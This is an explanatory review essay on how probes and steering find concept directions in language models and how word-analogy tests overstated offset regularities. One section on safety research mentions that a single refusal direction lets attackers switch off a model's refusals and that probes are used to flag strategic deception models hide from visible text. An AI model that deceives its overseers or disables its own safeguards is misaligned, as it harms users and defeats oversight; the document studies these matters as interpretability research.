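# Do linear concept directions in language models survive the known pitfalls of word analogy tests?

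## Concept directions and how they are found

A concept direction is a direction in a language model's internal numbers that represents a concept such as truth, refusal or deception. If a model has one, researchers can use simple arithmetic to read or change the concept while the model runs. The linear representation hypothesis holds that models represent concepts this way. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak version, in which some features of a text correspond approximately to directions, from a strong version, in which all or nearly all do. The claim that truth or refusal has a direction needs only the weak version, but general arguments for the hypothesis do not show that these particular concepts have directions.

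### Activations, dot products and angles

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token from the earlier ones. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates the vector, with each layer adding a change that depends on the token's own vector and those of earlier tokens. A token's vector after a given layer is called its activation, or hidden state, at that layer. The three open models that Sadeghi and Becker (2026) studied in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* have 32 or 48 layers, with several thousand numbers in each activation. Researchers often measure the activation at the end of a sentence because it can include information from the whole sentence.

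To compare two vectors, one multiplies them component by component and adds up the results. This is the dot product, a·b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … Dividing it by the lengths of both vectors leaves a number that depends only on the angle between them, the cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|), where |a| = √(a·a)

Cosine similarity is 1 for parallel vectors, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In a model with only two numbers per activation, "Paris is in France" might have the activation (5, 4) and "Paris is in Peru" the activation (3, 4). Their dot product is 5×3 + 4×4 = 31 and their lengths are about 6.4 and 5, so their cosine similarity is about 31/(6.4×5), or 0.97. The two activations point in almost the same direction, although one statement is true and the other false, because most of what they share is unrelated to truth.

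The more dimensions there are, the smaller a cosine can be and still be meaningful, because two random vectors with hundreds or thousands of components are almost always close to perpendicular. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) reports that a random direction had cosines of only 0.005 to 0.024 with the directions it found for positive and negative sentiment. Compared with those values, even a cosine of 0.2 would be far from chance.

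A cosine also depends on the scale of each axis. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but doubling the first component of both raises their cosine to 0.6. Training does not fix this scale. A model computes its next-word probabilities from dot products between its final activation and a vector for each word, so stretching an axis for the activations and shrinking it equally for the word vectors would leave every prediction unchanged. Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) make this point in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, and conclude that there is no obvious reason to expect ordinary angles to carry meaning.

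### Two ways to find a direction

Both standard methods start from two sets of texts, one with the concept and one without it. The difference in means averages the activations in each set and subtracts one average from the other:

v = μ₁ − μ₀

Here μ₁ is the average activation for texts that have the concept, and μ₀ is the average for texts that lack it. The dot product h·v gives a detection score for any new activation h.

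A linear probe is a classifier that predicts the label from a weighted sum of the activation's components:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The output p is the predicted probability that the concept is present. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b so that these probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible, and w then serves as the concept direction.

The two methods can give different answers on the same data. Suppose the imaginary model also processes two statements about copper:

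| Statement | Activation | Score on the difference in means, (2, 0) | Score on the probe, (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (5, 4) | 10 | 1 |
| Paris is in Peru (false) | (3, 4) | 6 | −1 |
| Copper is a metal (true) | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| Copper is a gas (false) | (−1, 0) | −2 | −1 |

The true statements average (3, 2) and the false ones (1, 2), so the difference in means is (2, 0), which is exactly what truth adds to an activation in this example. But the topic also moves the first number, by 4, so a true statement about copper scores lower on this direction than a false one about Paris. A probe with enough training settles on a multiple of (1, −1), which subtracts the second number from the first, cancelling the topic. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) describe how a probe tilts away from the truth direction to reduce interference when another feature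 varies in the data and its direction is not perpendicular to that of truth.

The usual measure of a detector is its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. The table allows four comparisons between a true and a false statement. The difference in means orders three of them correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75, and the probe orders all four correctly, so its AUROC is 1. AUROC measures only ranking. A monitor in use also needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm, and a detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms if the threshold does not suit the texts being monitored.

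Real models show the same gap, though not always. Sadeghi and Becker computed probes for truthfulness and sentiment with the formula w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹v, where v is the difference in means, Σ describes how the activations vary within each class, and I is the identity matrix. Raising λ reduces the effect of that variation, and when λ is very large, w points in the same direction as v. Their best probes reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. But Tigges and colleagues found a cosine of 0.99 between the two sentiment directions in the first layer of GPT-2 small, so the choice of method hardly mattered there.

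### Two ways to act on a direction

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α reverses its direction. Tigges and colleagues gave a model the opening of an enthusiastic film review and added increasingly negative multiples of their sentiment direction. The continuations became more negative but stayed mostly coherent. But a strong enough push in any direction disrupts a model, so a fair comparison between directions has to hold the disruption constant. Sadeghi and Becker do this by measuring how far each push shifts the model's predictions on neutral sentences.

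Ablation removes whatever part of an activation lies along a direction. With v̂ for the direction rescaled to length 1, the formula is:

h′ = h − (h·v̂)v̂

In the imaginary model, ablating the difference in means turns both Paris statements into (0, 4) and both copper statements into (0, 0), so no later layer could tell the true statement in each pair from the false one. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) reports ablating a direction for pleasant and unpleasant emotion at every layer and every token. Three language models became less accurate at classifying the sentiment of film reviews, while removing random directions had no such effect. Ablation tests whether the model needs the direction for a task, while steering tests whether a push along it is enough to change the output.

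The imaginary model also shows why a good detector can be a poor steering vector. Adding (2, 0) to the activation of "Paris is in Peru" gives (5, 4), which is the activation of "Paris is in France". Adding the probe's direction, (1, −1), gives (4, 3). The probe scores this as true, but the topic has also partly changed, because the activation now lies a quarter of the way from "Paris is in France" to "Copper is a metal".

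### Three meanings of "linear representation"

Park and colleagues point out that researchers use "linear representation" in at least three senses. In the first, which they call the subspace notion, matched pairs differ along a common direction, so "queen" minus "king" is parallel to "woman" minus "man". In the measurement sense, a linear probe can detect the concept, such as whether the coming text will be in French or English. In the intervention sense, adding a suitable vector changes only that concept, so the output switches from English to French but keeps its meaning.

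Park and colleagues prove links between these meanings, but their theorems assume that the concept already has a linear representation in a strict sense. The theorems also apply only to the vectors from which a model directly computes its next-word probabilities, not to the activations of intermediate layers, where most researchers look for truth and refusal. In those layers, evidence for one meaning is not automatically evidence for another, so experiments have to establish each separately.

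A probe may succeed by detecting something other than the intended concept. For example, Park and colleagues describe a dataset in which French texts are more often about men. A probe for French could then learn to use signs of gender, whereas the differences between matched French and English words would not contain them. A successful probe also does not show that the concept has only one direction. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, searched for directions that separate deceptive from honest arguments, removing each one they found before looking for the next. They found about 20 in one small model and nearly 100 in larger ones.

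A direction that detects a concept well may also steer it poorly. For truthfulness, the best probes in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments steered only 21 to 64% as strongly as the difference in means at the same side effect. For sentiment, the best probes steered about as well as the difference in means, which Sadeghi and Becker attribute largely to using different texts for probing and steering. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) gives a starker example from an attempt to make a model call external tools less often. A probe distinguished code headings from reasoning headings with an AUROC of 1.000. Steering with the probe left average tool use at 1.235, while steering with a difference in means of the same length reduced it to 0.235.

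*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) suggests that probes pick up patterns along directions that have little effect on the rest of the computation, which would explain these results. Confining probes to directions with a large downstream effect improved steering substantially, while median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

Successful steering is also limited as evidence. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal as an example in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. If activations at some layer predict refusal, refusal can be decoded from that layer, but the layer doesn't necessarily compute it. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the intervention works under the conditions of the test. This doesn't establish that it acts on the mechanism the model ordinarily uses, or that it would work on new kinds of prompt.

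### What safety research wants from concept directions

Marks and Tegmark argue that sufficiently large models represent the truth or falsehood of factual statements linearly. This would let an overseer check whether a model that outputs a falsehood internally represents it as false. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) report in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that one direction governs refusal in each of 13 open chat models. This gives safety researchers a way to study and control a central safeguard, but it also gives attackers a way to switch it off. A probe trained on simple honest and dishonest prompts reportedly also detects strategic deception, with AUROCs above 0.96 in earlier work that Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) review in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. Such a probe could flag deception that isn't apparent in a model's visible text.

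Google DeepMind has deployed probes in its Gemini models to guard against misuse for cyberattacks, as a result of work described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). The probes include designs more elaborate than a linear one. They are appealing partly because they add very little computation, since they use activations the model has already computed. Writing about oversight more broadly in *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute call methods that examine a model's internals a promising backstop as other ways of monitoring weaken, but not yet mature enough to replace them. If developers are to rely on such methods, it matters a good deal whether a "deception direction" tracks deception or something that happened to accompany it in the training examples.

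In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) reported that the word vectors learned by a simpler kind of language model encode relations as constant offsets. An offset is the difference between the vectors of two paired words, such as "queen" minus "king". Their evidence was a word analogy test. Linzen (2016) then showed in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* that the offset method could pass this test even if the offsets were inconsistent. Does the evidence for truth, refusal and deception directions have the same weakness?

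## How the word analogy test overstated its result

Mikolov and colleagues trained their language model on 320 million words of broadcast news. In its word vectors, "apple" minus "apples" was roughly equal to "car" minus "cars". They tested how well such regularities held by using vector arithmetic to answer analogy questions, such as "man is to woman as king is to…", where the answer is "queen". With the best vectors, this method found the right word for 39.6% of 8,000 questions about grammatical forms. Guessing would succeed far less than 1% of the time.

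The score counts correct words, however, while the claim is about offsets.

### The formula and the test set

Researchers write an analogy question as a : a* :: b : b*, with b* hidden. In the example, a is "man", a* is "woman", b is "king" and b* is "queen". If the offset is constant, b* − b equals a* − a, so b* should lie at the point a* − a + b. No word is likely to lie exactly there, so the solver returns the word x whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with that point:

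answer = the word x that maximises cos(x, a* − a + b)

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, call this formula 3CosAdd and show that it amounts to adding up three similarities. The tests normally rescale every word vector to length 1. The length of the target point is the same for all candidates and doesn't affect their ranking, so the solver in effect looks for the word with the highest value of

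cos(x, b) + cos(x, a*) − cos(x, a)

The test picks "queen" if it is close to "king" and "woman" but not too close to "man". But it can also pick a word mainly because that word is close to b, the word it would be paired with. *Within-pair similarity* is the closeness of the two words in a pair, whatever relation links them. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) warns that a test dominated by this similarity can give spurious results.

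Most later criticism concerns the larger Google analogy test set, which Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*. It has 8,869 semantic questions, such as which country a capital belongs to, and 10,675 syntactic ones, such as the plural of a noun. The researchers listed word pairs by hand for 14 relations and combined the pairs into questions, so 68 American cities and their states produced about 2,500 questions. Only the expected word counts as correct, so a synonym is an error. With vectors from their new skip-gram method, the solver answered 55% of the semantic questions and 59% of the syntactic ones correctly.

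### Solvers that do without the offset

Linzen ran the Google test with solvers that leave out or reverse part of the formula:

| Solver | Returns the word closest to |
|---|---|
| 3CosAdd | b + (a* − a) |
| ONLY-B | b |
| IGNORE-A | b + a* |
| ADD-OPPOSITE | b − (a* − a) |

None of these methods may return a, a* or b. ONLY-B is a no-offset baseline that returns the nearest neighbour of b, ignoring a and a*. IGNORE-A uses a* as an example of the kind of word wanted, but it has no offset to add because it leaves out a. ADD-OPPOSITE subtracts the offset from b instead of adding it.

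A small example shows how such solvers can succeed. Let b = (1, 0, 0) and b* = (0.9, 0.436, 0), and suppose the other pair has the offset a* − a = (0, 0, 0.3). The step from b to b* is (−0.1, 0.436, 0). Its dot product with the offset is 0, so the two are perpendicular, and the offset gives no help in finding b*. Suppose the vocabulary also contains a wrong answer, c = (0.6, 0, 0.8). The step from b to c is (−0.4, 0, 0.8), which has a cosine of 0.89 with the offset and so points in nearly the same direction. The solvers compare these words as follows:

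| Candidate | Cosine with b | Cosine with b plus the offset | Cosine with b minus the offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| b* | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| c | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.34 |

Once the rules exclude b, the test returns b* in every column, even with the opposite offset. The offset is too short to move the target out of b's neighbourhood, where b* is the nearest remaining word. A relation made up of such pairs would get a perfect score even though its offsets are perpendicular.

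Plural nouns come close to this in practice. In Linzen's experiment, ONLY-B found the right plural for 70% of the questions and ADD-OPPOSITE for 45%. Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017) note in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors* that the real offset scored only about 10 percentage points higher than ONLY-B. A high score on plurals therefore mostly shows that "bananas" is close to "banana".

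Other relations depend more on the offset. 3CosAdd beat the baselines in all 14 relations, and the baselines did poorly at turning adjectives into superlatives, so the test is better evidence for that relation. With the vectors that scored highest overall, 3CosAdd's accuracy was .60, which was .36 higher than ONLY-B's and .29 higher than IGNORE-A's. A solver that never computes an offset could therefore get about half of 3CosAdd's score.

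The overall score was also a poor guide to which vectors had the most consistent offsets. Linzen compared three sets of vectors that differed only in how much text around each word the training method used. The set with the narrowest context had the lowest accuracy, .53, but it beat IGNORE-A by .41, the largest margin of the three and so the best evidence for consistent offsets.

Linzen also reversed the questions. If "Chicago" and "Illinois" differ by the same offset as "Sacramento" and "California", subtracting that offset should lead from state to city as reliably as adding it leads from city to state. Reversing the questions lowered accuracy for cities and states from .69 to .17, partly because a state has many cities and the test accepts only one. Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025) note more generally in *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* that many words can be correct,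 to different degrees, when a solver has to produce the answer itself. But a country has only one capital, and accuracy for common capitals still fell from .90 to .53.

The average drop across relations was .11. ONLY-B's accuracy also changed when the questions were reversed, and its changes correlated with 3CosAdd's (r = .72). Since ONLY-B uses no offset, this suggests that much of the difference came from how the words are distributed around b.

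Rogers and colleagues looked at within-pair similarity directly. They used the Bigger Analogy Test Set, which has 98,000 questions on 40 relations, many of them harder than Google's. With GloVe, another widely used set of word vectors, the accuracy of 3CosAdd rose steeply with the similarity of b and b*:

| Cosine between b and b* | Accuracy of 3CosAdd |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 1.3% |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 7.1% |
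| 0.4 to 0.5 | 17.3% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 56.2% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 85.5% |

A nearby word is easier to find by any method, so this pattern alone does not show that the offset is useless. Rogers and colleagues saw a similar rise with a solver called LRCos. It learns from examples to recognise a class of words, such as words for women, and then returns the member closest to "king". But LRCos answered 44.3% of all questions correctly, compared with 26.1% for 3CosAdd, so the vectors contained information about these relations that the offset formula missed.

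Rogers and colleagues also kept b as "marry" and b* as "remarry" while taking the offset from ten other pairs of verbs with and without "re-". The similarity between b and b* was the same each time, so only a change in the offset could change the answer. The offset from "apply" and "reapply" led to "remarry", but the other nine led to "marries", "marrying", "eloped", "betrothed" or "fiancée". Some missed narrowly. With "engage" and "reengage", "eloped" had a cosine of 0.52 with the target, and "remarry" had 0.51. The offsets for even this simple relation vary enough to change the answer, though they may still have something in common.

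### The rule against returning an input word

In the three-dimensional example, b was always closer to the target than b* was. Real vectors behave the same way, and the typical answer to "man is to woman as king is to…" is "king". When Linzen let the solver return any word, it returned b for 93% of the questions and a* for another 5%.

Input-word exclusion, the rule that a solver may not return a, a* or b, hides this. Mikolov and colleagues' original paper gives the formula but not the rule, and the paper that introduced the Google test set mentions the rule only in parentheses. Three groups measured its effect on 3CosAdd. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) used word2vec vectors from Google News in *Fair is Better than Sensational*. Schluter (2018) used 300-dimensional GloVe vectors in *The word analogy testing caveat*, and Rogers and colleagues tested GloVe on the Bigger Analogy Test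 Set.

| Vectors and test | Accuracy with the rule | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Google News vectors, Google test | 74% | 21% |
| GloVe vectors, Google test | 72% | 19% |
| GloVe vectors, Bigger Analogy Test Set | 26% | 6% |

Schluter also compared GloVe vectors of different sizes. Going from 50 to 300 components raised the score from 46% to 72% under the usual rule, which stops the solver from returning the input words, but lowered it from 30% to 19% without the rule. The longer vectors looked much better at analogies only because of this rule.

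For inflections, such as plurals and past tenses, Rogers and colleagues found that without the rule, 3CosAdd ranked the correct word first in only 10.5% of cases but in the top three in 72.2%. The rule therefore usually removes one or two words ranked above the correct one. But as the plurals show, a word can rank near the top simply because it is close to b.

It is possible to work out how parallel two offsets must be for b* to beat b without the rule. Write o for a* − a and d for b* − b. With word vectors of length 1, b* beats b if

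b*·(b + o) > b·(b + o), which simplifies to o·d > |d|²/2

Without input-word exclusion, two equally long offsets pass the test only if their cosine is above 0.5 (an angle of less than 60 degrees). Excluding the input words removes this requirement, and in the example it let offsets with a cosine of 0 pass. The requirement is strict, since offsets with a cosine of 0.4 would fail even though random vectors with 300 components almost never have a cosine that high. The low scores without exclusion are therefore strong evidence against nearly identical offsets, but they don't rule out a weaker shared direction.

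When a solver succeeds because it is barred from repeating a word from the question, its success is not evidence about how the vectors are arranged. There is a reasonable case for this rule, since Linzen accepts that a person who understood the task would also avoid repeating those words. But the person would do so because of that understanding, whereas the programmer has built the restriction into the solver.

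The rule also makes some correct answers impossible. Rogers and colleagues give the example "snow is to white as sugar is to…", where the answer is "white", a word already in the question. In their GloVe results, accuracy generally rose as a* and b* became more similar, but it fell to 10% when the cosine similarity between the two was 0.9 or more. They attribute the drop to questions like this one.

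This matters most where researchers have used analogies as evidence of social bias. With the usual rule against returning input words, Nissim and colleagues' solver completed "he is to doctor as she is to…" with "nurse" and "man is to doctor as woman is to…" with "gynecologist". When they allowed input words, the answer to both was "doctor". The answer to "man is to computer programmer as woman is to…" also changed, from "homemaker" to "computer programmer". The usual rule ruled out these unbiased answers, whatever the vectors were like. But answering "doctor" doesn't show that the vectors are free of bias either, since a solver without the rule repeats an input word in answer to most questions. Nissim and colleagues accept, on other evidence, that word vectors contain human biases.

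### Scores that depend on the formula

Levy and Goldberg noticed that one of the three similarities in 3CosAdd can outweigh the others. They asked "London is to England as Baghdad is to…" using vectors built from counts of neighbouring words. The solver returned "Mosul", another Iraqi city, because it is so close to "Baghdad". They therefore proposed multiplying and dividing the similarities, a formula they call 3CosMul:

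answer = the word x that maximises cos(x, b) · cos(x, a*) / (cos(x, a) + 0.001)

The small constant prevents division by zero. The similarities and scores for the two candidates were:

| Candidate | Cosine with "England" | Cosine with "London" | Cosine with "Baghdad" | 3CosAdd | 3CosMul |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosul | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.244 | 0.244 | 0.236 |
| Iraq | 0.049 | 0.038 | 0.206 | 0.217 | 0.259 |

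Multiplication gives more weight to proportional differences. "Iraq" is about 1.6 times as similar to "England" as "Mosul" is, which is enough under 3CosMul to make up for its lower similarity to "Baghdad".

The change of formula also reversed the ranking of two kinds of vectors. On the Google test, 3CosAdd gave 62.7% for skip-gram vectors and 45.1% for the count-based ones, which suggests that neural training produces better offsets. With 3CosMul, the same vectors scored 66.7% and 68.2%. Because 3CosMul never adds an offset, a high score with it is also weaker evidence for constant offsets than the same score with 3CosAdd.

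The choice of formula mattered more when Nissim and colleagues allowed input words as answers. With input words excluded, 3CosAdd scored .74 and 3CosMul scored .75. With them allowed, the scores were .21 and .47. One likely reason is that b's perfect similarity to itself gives it a large advantage in 3CosAdd, and the multiplication in 3CosMul reduces that advantage.

Even 3CosMul often gave the same wrong answer to many questions about a relation. In Levy and Goldberg's results for skip-gram vectors, it returned "Fresno", a city in California, 82 times when the answer should have been a state. Wrong answers that came up ten or more times within a relation made up 39% of its errors with these vectors.

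The claim of constant offsets suggests a more direct score, which compares only the directions of the two offsets:

answer = the word x that maximises cos(x − b, a* − a)

Levy and Goldberg call this PairDirection. On the Google test it scored 14.5%, compared with 62.7% for 3CosAdd. PairDirection scored higher than 3CosAdd, 44.8% to 38.5%, on a test from SemEval, a series of shared language-processing tasks. In that test, the method ranks a short list of supplied word pairs by how well they fit a relation.

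The results differ because the SemEval candidates are pairs that are already related, so their direction is most of what remains to compare. On the Google test, the solver searches the whole vocabulary, which had 189,533 words in this experiment. For "man is to woman as king is to…", it can pick any word that is much more feminine than "king", royal or not. The word c in the three-dimensional example would also be chosen this way, with a score of 0.89 against 0 for b*. The 14.5% therefore shows that direction alone rarely singles out the right word, and that much of 3CosAdd's success on the Google test comes from closeness. It doesn't show that the offsets of related pairs point in unrelated directions.

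Levy and Goldberg also found that Mikolov and colleagues had used PairDirection for the SemEval test and 3CosAdd for their grammatical questions. The original paper did not mention this, but Levy and Goldberg confirmed it through their own trials and by writing to the researchers. The two results came from different scores, each the better one for its test, although they had seemed to support the same claim by the same method.

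Rescaling the vectors to length 1 also raised the score. Schluter found that 300-component GloVe vectors scored 71.9% on the Google test with rescaling and 65.3% without it. The original lengths averaged about 5 and varied from word to word, so rescaling discards part of what was learned in training.

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) introduced further choices in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, a well-known study of gender bias in word vectors. Instead of completing a given analogy, they searched for pairs of words x and y that differ in the same way as "she" and "he":

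score(x, y) = cos(she − he, x − y) if |x − y| ≤ δ, and 0 otherwise

The threshold δ keeps x and y reasonably close in meaning. Without it, they explain, the best partner for the vast majority of words would be "her", because "her" is so feminine. They set δ to 1, which limits the angle between x and y to 60 degrees when the vectors have length 1. They started with the 50,000 most frequent words and kept 26,377 after removing names, numbers and long phrases. Ten crowd workers judged each of the top 150 analogies. At least half of the workers considered the analogy a gender stereotype in 29 cases and appropriate in 72.

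Nissim and colleagues varied both settings for the query "man is to doctor as woman is to…":

| Vocabulary | δ = 0.8 | δ = 1.0 | δ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 words | doctors | nurse | woman |
| 50,000 words | doctors | midwife | woman |
| All words | gynecologist | gynecologist | nurse midwife |

"Gynecologist" is the 51,839th most frequent word, so a limit of 50,000 words narrowly excludes it. There is no list of correct answers for tuning either setting, and a researcher could get a stereotype or a neutral answer from the same vectors by changing the settings.

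Besides these analogies, Bolukbasi and colleagues' evidence for bias includes a measurement that doesn't require a solver to pick a single word. They measured where occupation names lie along the direction from "he" to "she". The positions correlated with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each occupation is (ρ = 0.51) and agreed closely between two sets of vectors (ρ = 0.81).

### Choosing which answers to report

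An analogy solver ranks the entire vocabulary, so a researcher who looks below the first answer has many chances to find a striking one. Nissim and colleagues traced an example through three versions of a 2019 paper by Manzini and others on racial and religious bias. Manzini's group meant to ask "black is to criminal as caucasian is to…", but by mistake they ran "caucasian is to criminal as black is to…". They found "police" among the top answers and reported it as the answer to the intended question. The reported analogy paired "police" with "caucasian", which supported their hypothesis, but the query they ran had paired it with "black".

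The next version corrected the query. When Nissim and colleagues tried to reproduce its six examples, an input word ranked above the reported answer in five of them. The third version used new examples, and in four of the six the reported answer was not even among the top ten. One of these was "christian is to familial as muslim is to…", for which the reported answer, "warzone", ranked 7,172nd on average in Nissim and colleagues' lists. The first five answers were "familial", "domestic", "marital", "bilateral" and "mutual". The reversed query had not raised suspicion, and a method that yields a suitable example whichever way round the question is put cannot test the hypothesis.

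Plots can mislead in a similar way. Papers on word vectors often show nearly parallel lines joining pairs such as countries and their capitals. To make these plots, researchers reduce hundreds of dimensions to two with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the selected words vary most. Schluter points out that this tends to produce nearly parallel lines whenever the two groups form separate clusters, because the main direction of variation then runs from one cluster to the other, and so do all the lines. The plot would look much the same if it paired the countries with the wrong capitals.

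Schluter also argues that training gives no reason to expect each nationality to line up with its own language. Training places words with similar contexts near each other, so "Dane" ends up near "Frenchman" and "Danish" near "French". Exchanging the vectors of "Dane" and "Frenchman" would leave the average similarity among nationalities unchanged but break the analogy with the languages. The argument probably goes too far, since "Dane" and "Danish" also share contexts, such as mentions of Denmark, and the exchange would separate them. But it does show that an analogy score leaves open whether a word's offset leads to its own partner or only towards the partner's group.

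## What a corrected analogy test found, and what carries over to concept directions

Word vectors with inconsistent offsets can pass the analogy test, so passing it is weak evidence that the offsets are consistent. This flaw isn't evidence that they are inconsistent, since the vectors may encode "capital of" as a direction that the test measured badly. Linzen criticised the test, not the claim that vectors encode relations as directions, and recommended measures of consistency that are less vulnerable to trivial answers. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar developed one in *Analogies minus analogy test* and found that several popular sets of word vectors do encode relations as directions, though some relations only barely.

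### What goes into an analogy score

As in the previous section, o is the offset a* − a and d is b* − b. The dot product behind 3CosAdd's score for the correct answer splits into three terms:

(b + o)·b* = b·b* + o·b* = b·b* + o·d + o·b

The first term, b·b*, is the within-pair similarity. The second, o·d, is large when the two offsets are parallel, which is what the test was supposed to measure. The last term, o·b, is the same for every candidate answer, so it can't affect which word is chosen.

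The split works for any candidate x if x − b takes the place of d. In the three-dimensional example of the previous section, with b = (1, 0, 0) and o = (0, 0, 0.3), it gives:

| Candidate x | Similarity to b | Offset term, o·(x − b) | o·b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| b* (correct) | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| c (wrong) | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.84 |

The order matches the earlier table of cosines, but the split shows that the offset adds only to the wrong answer's score.

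Fournier and colleagues calculated the same terms for the 40 relations of the Bigger Analogy Test Set, using word2vec vectors trained on Google News. Within-pair similarity was large. The offset term was almost always smaller, but positive for every relation.

As the previous section showed, the offset term is usually too small for b* to beat b when the solver may return input words. Fournier and colleagues found that real offsets are about as long as the word vectors, so the term is small because the offsets aren't parallel enough. Rogers and colleagues and Schluter had implied that the offsets might instead be too short, as in the three-dimensional example.

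### Measuring offsets against shuffled partners

How parallel is parallel enough? The *offset concentration score* (OCS) is the average cosine between the offsets of a relation:

OCS = the average of cos(oᵢ, oⱼ) over all pairs of different offsets oᵢ and oⱼ

The score is 1 if all the offsets are parallel and about 0 if they have no common direction. But a high score doesn't show that the vectors encode the relation. Suppose France is at (0, 1) and China at (0, −1), with Paris at (10, 1) and Beijing at (10, −1). Both offsets from country to capital are (10, 0), so their cosine is 1. If we wrongly pair France with Beijing and China with Paris, the offsets become (10, −2) and (10, 2), and their cosine is still 0.92. Most of the parallelism comes from the distance between the group of countries and the group of capitals. If the capitals were only 2 units away from the countries, the wrong pairs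 would have a cosine of 0.

The *pairing consistency score* (PCS) therefore compares correct pairs with permuted ones:

1. Calculate the cosine between every two offsets in the relation. Fifty word pairs give 1,225 cosines.
2. Keep the first words in place, shuffle their partners so that no word keeps its own, and calculate the cosines again.
3. Find the AUROC for telling the correct cosines from the shuffled ones, and average it over 50 shuffles.

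The score is the chance that the offsets of two correct word pairs are more parallel than those of two shuffled pairs. If it makes no difference which capital is matched with which country, the score is 0.5.

Shuffled partners are the right chance level because shuffling changes only the pairing and keeps the same words, the same distance between the two groups, and the same spread within each. Pairs of random words are much easier to beat, since their average OCS was .000. Even a single coherent group raises the score. When Fournier and colleagues replaced the first words of the encyclopedic relations with random words, the OCS was .204, slightly higher than for the real pairs.

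The results for word2vec were:

| Type of relation | OCS, real pairs | OCS, shuffled partners | OCS, mismatched categories | PCS, real pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflections, such as plurals | .295 | .111 | .147 | .851 |
| Derivations, such as "marry" and "remarry" | .156 | .088 | .120 | .679 |
| Encyclopedic, such as capitals | .198 | .170 | .260 | .559 |
| Lexical, such as antonyms | .031 | .015 | .093 | .539 |

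Fournier and colleagues made the mismatched categories by pairing the first words from one relation with the second words from another of the same type, such as singular nouns with past-tense verbs. These pairs share no relation, but in the encyclopedic group their offsets were more parallel than those of the real pairs (.260 against .198). The researchers suggest that the mismatched groups may lie further apart, which would have the same effect as moving the capitals from 2 units away to 10. The PCS doesn't have this problem and was .5, give or take .001, for all the artificial relations.

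Word2vec therefore encodes inflections as fairly consistent directions. For encyclopedic relations, the directions are only slightly more parallel with the correct pairs than when every word has the wrong partner. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that beating a chance level can reject a particular model of vectors without linear structure, but can't establish that the space is organised linearly. A PCS of .539 shows that pairing matters slightly, but an effect that small would be a poor basis for finding antonyms.

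The corrected measure also changes how vectors and relations rank. Numberbatch, a set of word vectors that draws on a graph of general knowledge, scored only 36.0% on inflection questions in the usual test, compared with 68.6% for word2vec, but it had the higher PCS for inflections, at .924. GloVe scored higher on encyclopedic relations (28.1%) than on derivations (16.7%) in the usual test, but its PCS was higher for derivations (.710) than for encyclopedic relations (.623). Fournier and colleagues also tested the vectors that the language model GPT-2 assigns to tokens before its first layer. Their PCS was .651 for inflections and .732 for derivations, but only .513 and .508 for the other two types of relation.

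Averaging offsets can make weak agreement look stronger. If N offsets of length 1 have a given OCS, their average cosine with their own mean direction is:

√(1/N + (N − 1)/N × OCS)

With 50 pairs, the cosine similarity between an offset and the mean offset is .14 even if the OCS is 0, because each offset contributes to the mean. An OCS of .198, the encyclopedic average, gives .46, but the .170 for shuffled partners gives .43, so .46 alone is not good evidence of a shared direction. The same caution applies to concept directions computed as a difference in means, because that difference is the average offset when the data come in pairs.

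Later work supports the conclusion that the regularity is real but modest. Fournier and Dunbar (2021), in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, describe the offsets as closer to perpendicular than to parallel, but more parallel than those of unmatched pairs. They also tested a proposed explanation for the regularity, that "king" and "woman" together occur in much the same contexts as "man" and "queen" together. It failed because, for a typical analogy, millions of other word pairs fitted better.

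Human ratings also suggest that parallel offsets capture part of what people recognise as a good analogy. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, asked people to rate 4,048 analogies completed by humans or language models. The models' answers got higher ratings on average. In GloVe vectors, this advantage was associated with more parallel offsets and less common words, but not with greater closeness to the words in the question. These results don't show how the language models produced their answers, because GloVe vectors are separate from the models' own.

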